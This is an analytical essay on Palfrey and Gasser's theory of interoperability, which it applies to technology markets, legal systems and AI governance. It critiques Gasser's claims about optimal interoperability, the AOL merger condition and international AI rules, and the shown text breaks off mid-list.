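# Urs Gasser's interoperability theory and its application to AI governance

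## What Palfrey and Gasser mean by interoperability

Interoperability, or "interop" for short, is the ability of different systems to exchange useful information and work together. Engineers use the word for computers and networks. The Swiss legal scholar Urs Gasser and his American colleague John Palfrey broadened the concept into a theory of how closely complex systems of any kind should connect, and Gasser later applied the theory to law and the governance of artificial intelligence.

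Gasser directed Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society and taught at Harvard Law School. He now holds a chair in public policy at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), where he is also dean of the School of Social Sciences and Technology, according to TUM's *Prof. Dr. Urs Gasser*. He and Palfrey met in 2002, when Gasser was a graduate law student at Harvard and Palfrey ran the Berkman Center (legalanthology.ch, *Solving for Interop*).

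Their theory grew out of case studies that research teams wrote at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland and at Harvard. An early study, from 2007, drew mainly on three cases, which the Berkman Klein Center's *Focus on interoperability* lists as copy-protected music, digital identity and "mashups" (web services that combine data from several sources). Microsoft paid part of the cost, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *eInnovation and ICT interoperability*. Microsoft was itself a party to one of the interoperability disputes that the two men later discussed. Later cases covered shipping containers, bar codes, health records and electricity grids. The resulting book, *Interop*, was the product of six years' research, Gasser (2012) wrote in a blog post of the same title.

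In *Interop* (2012), Palfrey and Gasser's working definition of interoperability in information technology is the ability to "transfer and render useful data and other information" between systems, applications or components. They decline to make it more precise, partly because people want different things from the same connection. The sender of an e-mail wants it to arrive in legible form, the internet provider has to carry it, and the police may want to intercept it. Interoperability also varies in degree and kind, so anyone who defined it by a single threshold would be deciding in advance what a good connection looks like. In interviews over many years, they met nobody who thought interoperability was bad in general, but found little agreement on anything else about it.

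### Four layers

Palfrey and Gasser divide complex systems into four layers. The technology layer is the hardware and code that let systems connect, usually through an agreed interface. At the data layer, the receiving system must be able to interpret the data it receives. A phone that receives an e-mail attachment but cannot open it fails at this layer, even though the connection works. At the human layer, the people at either end must understand the information and act on it, which takes a common language and some willingness to cooperate. The institutional layer covers social systems, above all law. Two companies in different countries that want to work together need a shared understanding of contract law, but their countries do not need identical legal systems.

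The upper layers usually depend on the lower ones, but Palfrey and Gasser care most about the upper ones. KMWorld's review, *Interoperability as a worldview*, notes that the book covers technology and data only briefly and concentrates on people and institutions.

Gasser applied all four layers to one example, payment by smartphone, in *Interoperability in the digital ecosystem* (2015), a discussion paper for the United Nations' International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The example's figures date from 2014 and early 2015.

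Apple Pay and Google Wallet both relied on near-field communication (NFC), a short-range radio link, so they worked only in shops with NFC terminals, which were rare at the time. Google Wallet ran on many Android phones, while Apple Pay ran only on the iPhone 6 and 6 Plus. Starbucks used bar codes instead, and so did CurrentC, a system that a group of American retailers including Walmart had recently announced.

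Payments needed a radio link, but the terminal and the bank also had to handle each service's data. Apple Pay sent the bank a one-time token instead of the card number, so that a thief who broke into a shop's records would find nothing reusable. The bank then had to match the token to an account. CurrentC's retailers switched off their NFC terminals to keep rivals out. Gasser places this decision at the data layer too, but it looks more like an institutional choice carried out by technical means. The layers are a useful checklist, but a single act can belong to more than one of them.

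Apple Pay was simple to use. Customers photographed their card once, then paid by holding the phone to the terminal and giving a fingerprint. CurrentC customers had to provide a passcode, bank account details and other identifying information. This difference arose at the institutional layer. Most services ran over the credit card network, whose rules determine how banks and shops get paid and whose fees came to about 2 per cent of each transaction. CurrentC's retailers wanted to avoid these fees, so they drew money directly from customers' bank accounts.

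By early 2015 customers were making over 7 million payments a week through the Starbucks app, more than 16 per cent of the chain's American transactions. Apple Pay had grown from six participating banks in September 2014 to 2,500 in March 2015, and nearly 700,000 retail locations accepted it. Google Wallet appeared to have few users. Gasser credits the success of Apple and Starbucks to their attention to the human and institutional layers, which is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The numbers of banks and shops show where Apple Pay was available, not how much people used it, and Gasser reports that nearly two thirds of its users had run into problems. The case better supports the narrower claim that a service can spread quickly even if it connects to fewer devices than its rival.

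### Working together without being the same

In May 1869 a ceremonial golden spike completed a railway connection across the United States. The many companies that built the lines often had different interests, and Palfrey and Gasser stress how little they had to share. The gauge of the track, the distance between the wheels and a few other technical specifications had to match so that trains could cross from one line to the next. The companies could still differ in the size and shape of their trains, how they hired staff and what they chose to carry. Similarly, the Swiss franc, the euro and the pound remain separate currencies, but intermediaries, rules and laws let people trade across them. In both cases the parties kept most of their differences and agreed only on the few things they needed to work together.

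Gasser treats compatibility as one specific form of interoperability, a design choice about a particular part. In 2014 the European Union adopted a directive that called for a common phone charger, which is a matter of compatible cables. The charger has almost no bearing on the much larger question of whether two phones can exchange messages or payments.

### Why the best level may be below the maximum

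Palfrey and Gasser regard interoperability as a means to other goals, so the level to aim for is the one that serves those goals best. They call this the optimal level, and it may be well below the maximum. Their most everyday example is a petrol station. The diesel nozzle is deliberately designed not to fit a petrol car, which protects the engine when a tired driver picks up the wrong nozzle. The pump's connection to the banks is similarly conditional, since it accepts the driver's card but would refuse a stolen one.

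Palfrey and Gasser claim three main, related benefits for interoperability: innovation, competition and consumer choice. When products from different firms work together, customers can leave one firm without giving up everything they have built around its product, so a newcomer can win them over with one good component instead of a complete system. Outsiders can also build on existing products. Palfrey and Gasser point to Twitter, which opened its programming interface to other developers in 2006 and by 2010 supported about 70,000 applications, almost all of them made by others.

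They also warned that a company might close such an interface once others depended on it. In 2015 Gasser reported that Twitter had restricted its interface to capture traffic and advertising revenue, and that several independent applications could not sustain their business afterwards.

Other drawbacks are weaker privacy and security, homogeneity and lock-in. The more systems connect, the more parties can reach personal data, and a thief with one stolen Facebook password can enter every site that accepts the Facebook login. Homogeneity spreads faults. OpenSSL, a program for encrypting internet traffic, ran on an estimated 66 per cent of the internet, so its Heartbleed flaw was just as widespread. Lock-in occurs when so many parties rely on a shared arrangement that nobody can easily replace it. Palfrey and Gasser's example is air traffic control, which can get stuck with outdated technology.

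Gasser argues in the ITU paper that these risks come largely from how interoperability is implemented, not from interoperability itself. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that there is an optimal level of interoperability, because if careful design could remove every drawback, more would always be better. Good design can probably do a lot to reduce the privacy and security risks. Homogeneity and lock-in are harder to prevent through design because they result from the success of a shared standard, and these two risks mostly explain how a system could have too much interoperability.

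### Thierer's objection and the AOL dispute

The policy writer Adam Thierer reviewed the book in June 2012 for the Technology Liberation Front, a blog opposed to government intervention in technology. He admired the book but objected to the word "optimal". Palfrey and Gasser want governments to help bring systems to the optimal level of interoperability, in the public interest, but they give regulators no test for recognising that level. Thierer likened this to the "I-know-it-when-I-see-it" standard in speech regulation, which leaves everyone subject to the taste of whoever is in charge. He still called the book excellent in *On Doctorow's Adversarial Interoperability* (2020), on the same blog.

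Thierer bases this view on an argument about knowledge from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Nobody knows in advance which standards will serve people best. Firms and customers find out by trial and error, and a regulator who imposes a standard cuts that process short. Thierer would therefore leave almost everything to the market, with antitrust law as the remedy once someone has shown harm to consumers. He points out that the major video game consoles have never interoperated, yet Atari, Nintendo, Sega, Sony and Microsoft kept overtaking one another with better machines.

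Palfrey and Gasser had already conceded part of this in their book. They write that firms may innovate harder when they hope to win a whole market, and give Apple's iTunes as an example. But they argue that competition still favours innovation across a market as a whole, and that users and outsiders also innovate when a platform is open to them. The example of consoles doesn't settle the question, because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed with a common standard, and so Thierer also lacks the knowledge he says regulators lack.

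The two sides also disagree about how much the government's intervention in instant messaging mattered. America Online (AOL) dominated instant messaging around 2000 and blocked messages from rival services. In 2001, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved AOL's merger with the media company Time Warner, with a condition about messaging. In a passage that Thierer quotes, Palfrey and Gasser call the government's role "key in establishing a more interoperable ecosystem", and by his account they credit the FCC with cutting AOL's market share. Thierer calls this a huge stretch. He says that rivals and new software weakened AOL and that the mandate "wasn't needed at all".

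The FCC's own documents fit neither account very well. Tristani explains in *Separate Statement of Commissioner Gloria Tristani* that the inquiry began with blocked text messages, but the condition left AOL free to keep its text messaging closed. According to the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2003), the condition barred the merged company only from offering new streaming-video features over its own broadband lines until it met one of several tests, chiefly by interoperating with competitors.

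The market shares count against the book. AOL's share fell from 75.3 per cent in March 2000 to 61.5 per cent in December 2000, before the condition existed, and then only to 58.5 per cent by February 2003. The last figure is not strictly comparable, because the firm that supplied the data changed its counting method in October 2002. In the book's defence, the merger review may already have been putting pressure on AOL, whose representatives had to answer questions about interoperability at an FCC hearing in July 2000. Even so, the timing makes it hard to credit the condition itself with most of the fall.

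Thierer's version has problems too. The FCC never imposed interoperability on text messaging, so the episode cannot show that such a mandate would have been unnecessary. By 2003 the market had produced competitors but little interoperability. Microsoft and Yahoo did not connect their services to each other, and AOL had only agreed with Microsoft to explore the idea. People with friends on several networks could use Trillian, a program that combined the separate services in one place. The FCC majority lifted the condition that August because AOL had not taken over the market as feared. Two commissioners dissented, noting that AOL still had more users than all its competitors combined.

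### Case by case, and with which tools

Palfrey and Gasser expected readers to find the theory vague. They write that it provides a framework and no single prescription, and call this "a feature, not a bug". They want the state to lead on emergency communications, since public safety is at stake and the standard is simple to set. They would leave e-mail standards to industry, which has the expertise. They think most cases call for a mixture.

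In Xconomy's *Can We Be Too Connected?*, the journalist Wade Roush told Palfrey that the book never says how much interoperability is right. Palfrey called the criticism fair and added that optimal levels exist but depend on the context. Roush also asked whether anything could prove the theory wrong if every success counts as the right amount of interoperability and every failure as too much or too little. Palfrey began by naming the subjects where he thinks the theory is strongest, such as innovation, consumer choice, privacy and security in systems that depend heavily on flows of data. Narrowing the scope helps, but to test the theory, someone would have to state the optimal level for a system before seeing how the system turned out.

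Palfrey responded to the claim that markets will solve these problems by telling Harvard Law School that companies design for their own interests, and that social media firms in particular had neglected privacy. This is a reason for someone to protect privacy, but it does not show that regulators would know the right level. Palfrey and Gasser accept in their conclusion that anyone's ability to predict outcomes in the most complex and connected systems is limited. Thierer starts from much the same premise.

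Thierer had also wanted a matrix of policy options with the strengths and weaknesses of each. Gasser's 2015 paper for telecommunications regulators has something close to one, which compares the tools on effectiveness, efficiency and flexibility. Effectiveness is how much interoperability a tool creates and sustains, and how well that interoperability serves the goals behind it. Efficiency concerns the costs to companies, users and governments, including unintended ones. Flexibility is how well the tool fits the particular market and adapts to new technology.

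| Tool | Effectiveness | Efficiency | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing of patents and other rights | Depends on the owner's willingness and terms | Fairly high | High, but may shrink once one technology dominates |
| Technical collaboration between firms | Fairly high | Fairly high, until the partners become too many | Fairly high |
| Voluntary standards | Potentially high, though patent holders can block them | Fairly low | Good at first, with a risk of freezing old technology |
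| Standards that government imposes | Very high | Low | Very low |
| Compulsory disclosure of technical information | Depends on how much firms disclose, and to whom | Depends on the design | Fairly high, with little risk of lock-in |
| Labelling rules | Hard to assess | Probably better than imposed standards or disclosure | High |
| Government purchasing | High only where the state is a big enough buyer | Sometimes low | Fairly low |
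| Competition law | Moderate, and often late | Low | High |

Some of these entries rest on real cases. Ghana's central bank, for instance, prohibited exclusive partnerships between mobile operators and banks, and every operator offering banking services ended up with at least three partner banks. Gasser groups this rule with compulsory disclosure. Most of the ratings, though, are general judgements that aren't based on measurements. Gasser adds that the weights change with the situation. For emergency numbers, a government may accept a rigid standard because it needs one that works everywhere at once.

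The comparison helps a regulator who already knows what should connect, and why, to see what each tool is likely to cost and how hard it will be to undo. It does not help the regulator decide what should connect, or how closely, which was the centre of Thierer's complaint. It also does not solve the problem of knowledge. Gasser advises governments that want to shape a market through their purchasing to act early, before industry practices become fixed, which is also when they know least about where the technology is going. The FCC faced this problem in 2001. Its condition on AOL was fairly flexible, with an expiry date and a way for the company to seek release, but it still kept AOL out of video messaging for two and a half years without producing the interoperability it was meant to secure.

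## How different legal systems can work together without becoming the same

In a 2015 paper for the ITU, Gasser defines legal interoperability as the process of making legal norms work together across jurisdictions. The jurisdictions can be separate countries, or a national government and the states within it. The earlier *Interop* also has a chapter on the subject.

*Fostering innovation and trade in the global information society* (Gasser and Palfrey, 2011) gives food safety rules as an example. If two countries' rules are compatible, goods can move between them more easily. Compatible requirements for doctors and lawyers likewise help them work abroad, and Switzerland and the European Union (EU) have a list of professions they mutually recognise.

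In *Interoperability Case Study* (2012), written for the research series behind *Interop*, Félix Tréguer calls two legal systems interoperable when the cost of their differences is low enough for people, goods and services to move easily between them. An American patent owner has little to adapt to in the EU, where the laws and their enforcement are much like those at home. The same owner runs a greater risk in a country whose law encourages the transfer of foreign technology to local companies. Measuring interoperability this way doesn't require comparing laws line by line, but the result depends on whose costs one counts, since the law that troubles the American patent owner may suit the local company very well.

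### Law as a tool and law as a system

Governments can use law to help technologies work together. In 2006 France created a regulatory body through which software publishers and manufacturers could request, for a fee, the information they needed to work with a competitor's copy-protected products. Law can also prevent interoperability, as when Apple relied on copy protection to keep its iTunes store closed, and American and EU law prohibited breaking such protection, even just to build a compatible player.

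Legal interoperability is a property of the laws themselves, and it can work against interoperable technology. In 1996 the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) adopted two treaties that brought countries' copyright laws closer together and included a ban on breaking copy protection. Gasser and Palfrey acknowledge that the ban made it easier for companies to design closed devices, which reduced technical interoperability.

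Technology that connects countries also creates demand for laws that work together. As more personal data crossed the Atlantic, the EU and the United States agreed on the Safe Harbor framework, which let American companies receive European data if they followed certain privacy principles. The European Court of Justice struck it down in October 2015, a few months after Gasser's paper was published.

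### The argument against a world law

Gasser's case against a single "world law" runs roughly as follows:

1. Uniform law is unattainable, because harmonisation cannot remove every cultural difference between countries.
2. It is also undesirable, because jurisdictions with different laws compete productively and learn from one another.
3. Some legal interoperability is valuable, because it promotes trade, competition and innovation.
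4. Some friction between legal systems is valuable too, especially for security.
5. Governments should therefore aim for an optimal level of legal interoperability, not the maximum.

The claim that uniform law is unattainable is easy to defend. Even countries that signed the same WIPO treaties implemented them differently in national law, and their courts then interpreted those laws differently. Political disagreements go deeper than these legal differences. The Swiss legal scholar Rolf H. Weber (2014), in *Development of a “Global Cyberspace Framework” (GCF)*, describes how a 2012 conference in Dubai split over government control of the internet. The countries that wanted more control, including Russia, China and Saudi Arabia, had a slight majority.

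Few people propose one law for everything, and the more realistic proposals concern a single field. By 2011, for example, some American think tanks had suggested a "TRIPS for data", modelled on the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS). The general fact that cultures differ does not mean that such a treaty must fail.

Gasser's second premise is that legal variety is a source of knowledge. He writes in the revised version of his paper, published in ITU's *Trends in Telecommunication Reform 2016*, that jurisdictions learn from each other "by experimenting with new laws and policies". A single shared law would end some of those experiments. Critics of the EU's common rules on company takeovers raised this fear.

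Variety is not always productive, as Gasser and Palfrey's own example of intellectual property shows. Until the late nineteenth century, each country designed its intellectual property law to suit itself. Most of these laws largely ignored the rights of foreign authors and inventors, and some countries took what others had created. The Paris Convention of 1883 and the Berne Convention of 1886 began to change this. Competition between jurisdictions probably works best when each country bears the harmful effects of its own laws. It also requires people and companies to be able to move, since a company that cannot leave cannot choose a better law. The second premise therefore presupposes some legal interoperability.

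The economic benefits of legal interoperability are plausible, but the evidence is mostly thin. Registering one trademark for the whole EU costs less than registering several national ones, and this kind of saving is hard to dispute. The larger claim, that it drives innovation and growth, rested in 2011 on what Gasser and Palfrey called "anecdotal evidence". They also cite studies that find a positive correlation between intellectual property protection and trade, but concede that the effects of harmonising it are difficult to measure.

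The premise that friction between legal systems can be useful is the weakest. Gasser reasons that viruses often exploit systems that many people share. If countries' laws fit together less well, a greater variety of systems may develop, and an attack on one will do less damage elsewhere. He gives no example of this happening. The Heartbleed flaw affected websites under many different legal systems because they used the same program. Legal differences protect people from such flaws only if they change which software people install.

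If both interoperability and friction have some value, the best level of interoperability lies somewhere between none and complete. There is no way to tell from this argument where that level is, so Thierer's complaint about the word "optimal" applies to law as well. The 2011 chapter proposes a more practical rule, under which lawmakers should treat legal interoperability as the default and check each new law against it, much as the Swiss government considers EU law in every legislative project. They could still depart from the default for a good reason. This rule is easier to apply than an optimum, although it favors interoperability more than Gasser's later paper does.

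### China and Twitter

China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. To satisfy its trading partners, it had to change many laws and pass several new ones. It amended its laws on joint ventures and foreign-owned companies and made large changes to its intellectual property law. Gasser points out that its intellectual property law still differs from American and European law but is "dramatically closer" to them than it was a few decades earlier.

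China's entry into the WTO looks more like convergence under pressure than coexistence. China chose to join, but it had to change its laws to do so, and Gasser mentions no change in its partners' laws. The differences that remained were ones those partners could accept. A Chinese study that Gasser and Palfrey cite links WTO entry to a surge in foreign investment, which supports the premise about trade. But membership also lowered tariffs and opened markets, so the legal changes don't account for the whole increase.

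Twitter is a better example of coexistence. As it expanded into more countries, it received more demands to remove posts. By Gasser's account, it first deleted such posts worldwide, so one country's law determined what users everywhere could read. Later it used geolocation to hide a post only from users in the country that demanded its removal, which let each country keep its own law without imposing it on the others.

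The solution had drawbacks. Twitter had to build and run the blocking system, so in Tréguer's terms it bore the cost of adaptation. Users in different countries no longer saw the same service, and people in the country that demanded removal still lost access to the post. Twitter handled the conflict between the laws by technical means, but the laws themselves became no more compatible.

In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo to block French users from an auction of Nazi memorabilia, which was legal in the United States, where Yahoo was based. Gasser and Palfrey treat the case as a failure that shows how incompatible laws can harm online trade, but the court demanded roughly what Twitter later chose to do, which was to block content by country. Blocking by country is worse than keeping a service open to everyone but better than deleting content worldwide. *Jurisdiction on the Internet* is more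 pessimistic about such conflicts over takedowns and user data. It warns of a "legal arms race" that could damage human rights and cybersecurity, whereas Gasser hoped some friction would protect security.

### Five instruments

In *Legal Interoperability as a Tool for Combatting Fragmentation*, a 2014 paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, Weber presents legal interoperability as a remedy for fragmentation, the division of the law into conflicting national rules. Countries can make their laws more interoperable through at least five instruments: harmonisation, mutual recognition, reciprocity, cooperation and standardisation.

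Harmonisation makes the content of laws the same or nearly the same. Countries can do this by treaty, as with TRIPS, which sets minimum standards for protecting intellectual property and lets each member exceed them. They can also copy a model law, such as the United Nations' model law on commercial arbitration, which each country can adjust slightly (Sabbah, 2024, *Framework Interoperability*). Businesses then have fewer differences to learn, but a treaty is hard to amend once many countries have signed it.

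Under mutual recognition, each jurisdiction keeps its own rules but accepts compliance with the other's. The best-known example is the *Cassis de Dijon* case of 1979. Germany had refused to admit a French blackcurrant liqueur because it contained too little alcohol. The European Court of Justice ruled, in effect, that a product lawfully sold in one member state may be sold in the others unless an important public interest justifies barring it.

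Someone still has to decide which differences are harmless. Nicolaidis and Shaffer (2016) write in *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes* that governments can make this judgement alone or together, and that much recognition results from unilateral reforms. Similar laws are not enough for recognition, because a regulator may insist on its own test even when the foreign rule is identical. Slaw's *Mutual Recognition of Methods of Authentication* (2020) makes a similar point about electronic authentication, calling harmonisation "a good start" that does not lead all the way to mutual recognition.

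Under reciprocity, a country gives foreigners a right only if their home country gives the same right in return. For instance, a court may enforce foreign judgments only from countries that enforce its own. The two countries' rules can otherwise differ. Reciprocity puts pressure on the other government, but when the bargain fails, individuals who had no part in it bear the losses. The Berne Convention instead required each member to treat foreign authors like its own.

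Cooperation mainly concerns enforcement. Agencies share information, coordinate investigations and help one another gather evidence, while each applies its own law. This requires some trust. Sabbah notes that countries with treaties on mutual assistance in criminal cases accept that each other's procedures are basically valid and fair, despite their differences.

Standardisation gives the parties a common technical specification or procedure that their laws can refer to. Technical experts usually write the standard, so it can change without a new treaty. But a standard cannot settle a disagreement about what the law should permit. The internet's technical standards connected French users to Yahoo's American auction site, but France and the United States still disagreed about whether the auction was legal.

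Harmonisation fits awkwardly in this list because it makes laws the same, while Gasser writes that the point is to make legal systems work together without making them all the same. The 2011 chapter adds to the problem by describing degrees of legal interoperability that range from roughly harmonised norms to identical ones. On that scale, more interoperability means more sameness. Weber, in *Global Law in the Face of Datafication and Artificial Intelligence*, similarly places the options between full harmonisation and complete fragmentation. He warns that too much interoperability makes the common rules hard to manage and neglects social and cultural differences, while too little hinders ordinary dealings.

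Tréguer's measure avoids most of this difficulty. Two countries can reduce the cost of moving between them by adopting identical rules, or by keeping different rules and recognising each other's. Harmonisation is one means among several, and countries can limit it to the few rules that have to match, so that their systems as a whole stay different. How different they stay depends on which rules the countries harmonise. A common customs form changes little, whereas China's new intellectual property law changed what its own companies were allowed to do.

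### What the European Union shows

Most countries combine these instruments with little planning. The OECD's *Why does international regulatory co-operation matter and what is it* describes international regulatory cooperation as mostly following "a path of least resistance". It names two exceptions, the EU and the mutual recognition arrangement between Australia and New Zealand.

Tréguer's case study focuses on the EU's 1995 data protection directive. Member states had begun to pass different privacy laws, which threatened to obstruct the flow of personal data between them. The EU could build on earlier work, especially the 1980 privacy guidelines from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and a 1981 Council of Europe convention. It chose a directive, which binds member states to a result but lets them decide how to achieve it in national law. An EU regulation,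 by contrast, applies directly and overrides conflicting national law.

Several mechanisms were meant to keep the national laws compatible. The European Commission monitored how member states carried out the directive and could take them to the European Court of Justice. In March 2010 the court ruled that Germany had failed to guarantee the independence of its data protection authorities. National courts could ask the Court of Justice how to interpret EU law. The heads of the national authorities met in a working party, which in March 2006 started a joint investigation into private health insurers.

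Even so, the directive worked unevenly. In 2004 the European Parliament complained that late and inconsistent implementation had blocked some cross-border business, though the Commission reported that the remaining differences did not prevent companies from operating in several member states. The EU later replaced the directive with a regulation, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. In data protection, the EU eventually preferred more uniformity to the flexibility that Tréguer had praised. Copyright law had a similar weakness. Gasser and Palfrey judge that a directive harmonised the scope of protection but not the exceptions, such as those for private copying or quotation.

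Tréguer also warns that EU laws can create lock-in. They are often fragile compromises between many governments, which makes them hard to reopen, and once in force they can prevent a member state from trying something better.

The most serious resistance was based on national constitutions. The European Court of Justice held in 1964 that EU law takes precedence over national law, and in 1970 that it takes precedence even over national constitutions. Germany's Constitutional Court objected in 1974 that the European treaties did not protect fundamental rights, and it reserved the power to apply Germany's own. In Tréguer's account, this pushed the European court to protect such rights itself. The German court then agreed not to apply German fundamental rights to EU law as long as that protection remained adequate. In 2004 the European court in turn allowed Germany to ban a violent game on grounds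 of human dignity, although the ban restricted trade.

A national court refused to give way, and the common legal order improved as a result. This is better evidence that friction can be useful than Gasser's argument about viruses. But the improvement took decades and depended on judges who wanted to find a solution. Tréguer attributes much of the EU's success to shared history and values, and doubts that countries elsewhere will give up as much sovereignty. Sabbah sees a similar limit in the United Nations' negotiations on cybercrime, and asks whether interoperability will exist only within groups of politically aligned countries.

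### Who has to adapt

Gasser writes that legal interoperability can help countries rise in the global economy, but warns that it can also reinforce existing power structures. He says the outcome depends on the choices people make. He refers to Weber's paper but does not explain how either effect comes about.

A country with a large market can make access conditional on changes to other countries' laws, as China's trading partners did with China. The EU does something similar with personal data, which can flow freely to an outside country if the European Commission decides that the country's privacy protection is adequate. Sabbah calls this interoperability "one sided" because only the outside country adapts. That country may still gain easier trade and perhaps better privacy for its citizens, but it had little say in the rules.

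Tréguer's measure can hide this imbalance. Suppose a poorer country gives up its rules on technology transfer and adopts American-style patent law. The American patent owner's costs fall, so measured by those costs, the two systems have become more interoperable. But local companies that used to learn from foreign technology may now have to pay for it. Mutual recognition would share the burden more evenly, since each side has to accept some of the other's rules. However, a country that can get its own rules adopted abroad has less reason to offer it.

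## How Gasser applies the idea to AI governance

Gasser first applied interoperability to AI in 2017, when few governments had rules written for AI. In *A Layered Model for AI Governance*, Gasser and Almeida (2017) wrote that a future AI governance system would have to deal with different values in different places and "provide for interoperability among different frameworks and approaches". They cited *Interop* on this point but did not explain how to achieve such interoperability.

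Gasser and Almeida's model divides AI governance into three layers. The technical layer contains the data and algorithms, with principles such as accuracy, auditability and fairness. The ethical layer holds principles that apply to every kind of AI, many of them drawn from human rights. The social and legal layer covers laws and institutions, such as an agency that certifies AI systems. For example, if an insurer's software charged some people more because of their gender or age, an audit of the algorithm could reveal the pattern, which would be wrong under the principle of equal treatment, and a regulator could stop it. Gasser and Almeida expected standards and principles to come first and legislation to follow as applications matured.

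These three layers from 2017 classify the instruments that govern AI, even within a single country. They are easy to confuse with the four layers of interoperability, which are the levels at which two systems have to connect. A regulator could have good rules in all three governance layers and still be unable to use a foreign regulator's audit, because the two countries record results differently or their laws require different evidence.

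### A field without a final authority

By March 2024 there were several hundred sets of ethical principles for AI and hundreds of legislative and regulatory measures. In *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field*, a book chapter completed that month, Gasser describes this as polycentric governance, a concept from the political economist Elinor Ostrom. Many decision-makers have overlapping responsibilities, and none has final authority over the whole.

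The United States alone had an executive order, bills in Congress, state and city laws, special rules for health and transport, voluntary commitments by companies, and standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Gasser compares the field to a tropical garden. *Governing AI With Intelligence* (Gasser, 2024), a magazine essay from the same year, compares it to the Amazon.

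"Polycentric" describes AI governance as a whole. The EU still has final authority over what companies may sell in the EU, but no higher body can resolve a conflict between its rules and those of a non-EU country.

Gasser also warns against copying AI laws from one place to another. A law's effects depend on older laws, market structure, cultural attitudes and the interests of powerful companies, so the same text can have different effects elsewhere. He cites research by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan on privacy in the United States and Europe. They found that awareness, management support and professional culture were critical whatever approach lawmakers had chosen. He also cites Angela Zhang's finding that China's strict rules on generative AI looked much weaker in practice, because the authorities hesitated to enforce them during a technological race and an economic slump.

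Both studies support the claim that the text of a law does not determine its effects, but neither is about a copied law that failed. Gasser's example of that is the GDPR, which he calls "a cautionary tale", but he does not name a country that copied it badly.

Lawmakers often borrow from one another, as Gasser also describes. Members of the US Congress have consulted one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the EU's AI Act, and the Act inspired Brazil's AI bill. His warning makes most sense as one against importing whole laws without adapting them. Borrowing a single idea, such as a test environment for new products, is less risky.

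### Convergence, divergence and a third view

Because AI rules differ so much in type and context, Gasser compares the concepts behind them rather than their individual provisions. He finds three zones: convergence, divergence and interoperability.

The rules converge on risk-based approaches, regulatory sandboxes and standards. Under a risk-based approach, systems that could do more harm face stricter requirements. The EU's AI Act prohibits some uses and makes developers show that high-risk systems meet its requirements before selling them. The Canadian and Brazilian bills also grouped systems by risk. In a regulatory sandbox, companies test new products under lighter rules and a regulator's supervision. Spain, Germany and Singapore were using or promoting sandboxes for AI, and Brazil was preparing one. Companies that follow certain European standards may be presumed to comply with the AI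 Act.

This agreement is fairly shallow. The label "risk-based" covers both a binding European law and NIST's risk management framework, which is voluntary for American companies. Gasser acknowledges that the approaches still differ substantially in practice. Two countries that both rely on standards may also rely on different ones.

The rules differ in scope, definitions, commitment to individual rights and enforcement. The AI Act covers public and private uses of AI across the economy, while the US executive order worked mainly through federal agencies. Many countries have moved towards the OECD's definition of AI, but terms such as "foundation model" (a general model on which developers build other products) remained contested. The executive order did not immediately give individuals the same legal protection as the AI Act and the GDPR, and Singapore's framework is voluntary. The EU leaves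 most enforcement to its member states and has a European board to coordinate them. Brazil's bill would create a new authority. The United States was expected to depend heavily on the Federal Trade Commission, which has no comprehensive mandate for AI.

Gasser then offers interoperability as a view that "transcends the binary division" between convergence and divergence. Two sets of rules can differ and still work together, so counting their similarities and differences does not show how interoperable they are.

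Gasser does not say which of these differences interoperability could bridge, but some are clearly harder than others. Regulators can translate between definitions, at least where they overlap. They can also enforce their own laws in their own ways and still accept the same test results as evidence. Differences in rights are the hardest to bridge. If one country lets people challenge a decision made by AI and another does not, a common vocabulary or test will not give people in the second country that right.

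Gasser is cautious about applying interoperability to AI governance. He calls the chapter "predominantly descriptive", reports only "early traces" of an interoperability approach, and presents that approach as a potential way forward. He considers detailed recommendations problematic because there is so little evidence about what works. He argues firmly against uniformity in his 2015 paper on law, but does not repeat that argument for AI in the chapter.

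### Principles and cooperation

Gasser mentions the five legal instruments, from harmonisation to standardisation, but says only that some of them might be relevant to AI. He spends more time on international principles and on cooperation between governments, companies and researchers.

According to Gasser, the OECD's AI principles and UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI have often shaped laws and voluntary rules in various countries. The G7's Hiroshima Process set common principles for organisations that develop advanced AI, while acknowledging that jurisdictions might implement them differently. The United Nations (UN) General Assembly's 2024 resolution on AI goes furthest in its wording by encouraging "internationally interoperable" ways of identifying, testing and reducing the risks of AI systems. Gasser is connected to these efforts through his team at TUM, which works with UNESCO,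 the OECD and the ITU, according to TUM's *AI Governance*.

The OECD's definition of AI is the most concrete achievement here. Gasser builds his working definition around it, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI uses nearly the same words. Regulators who share the definition can at least agree on which systems they are discussing. Broad principles help less, because two governments can endorse fairness without agreeing on how to test for it.

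The UN continued this approach at its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, where the Swiss minister Albert Rösti called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026). In a UN transcript, the facilitator of a session on interoperability compares AI rules to electrical systems. Countries use different plugs and voltages, yet travellers' laptops work because adapters and common standards connect them. The comparison captures Gasser's idea well and also shows a limit. A simple adapter changes the shape of a plug but not the voltage, and some differences between AI laws likewise need more than a simple adapter.

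"Multistakeholder" work involves companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments. Gasser's examples include the Partnership on AI, which has published best practices for synthetic media, and the World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance. ETH Zurich and the Swiss government run a network for red teaming, in which testers attack a generative AI system to find its weaknesses. Its members work together to disclose, replicate and fix safety problems. The network is the clearest case of interoperability among his examples because one team has to describe a flaw clearly enough for another to reproduce it. Published guidance may be useful, but it is not evidence that any two countries' rules work together better.

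### Modularity

Gasser's remaining route is modularity, dividing governance into components that several regimes can share. Countries that cannot agree on a whole AI law might still use the same method for risk assessments or the same code of practice. He supports this by citing a proposal about online platforms by Chris Riley, a former policy director at Mozilla, and Susan Ness, a former FCC commissioner who also commented on a draft of his chapter.

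Riley and Ness (2022), in *Modularity for International Internet Governance*, illustrate the idea with researchers who want access to data held by platforms. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give access to outside researchers who have passed a vetting process, and a bill in the US Congress contained a similar requirement. A shared module for vetting would work in five steps:

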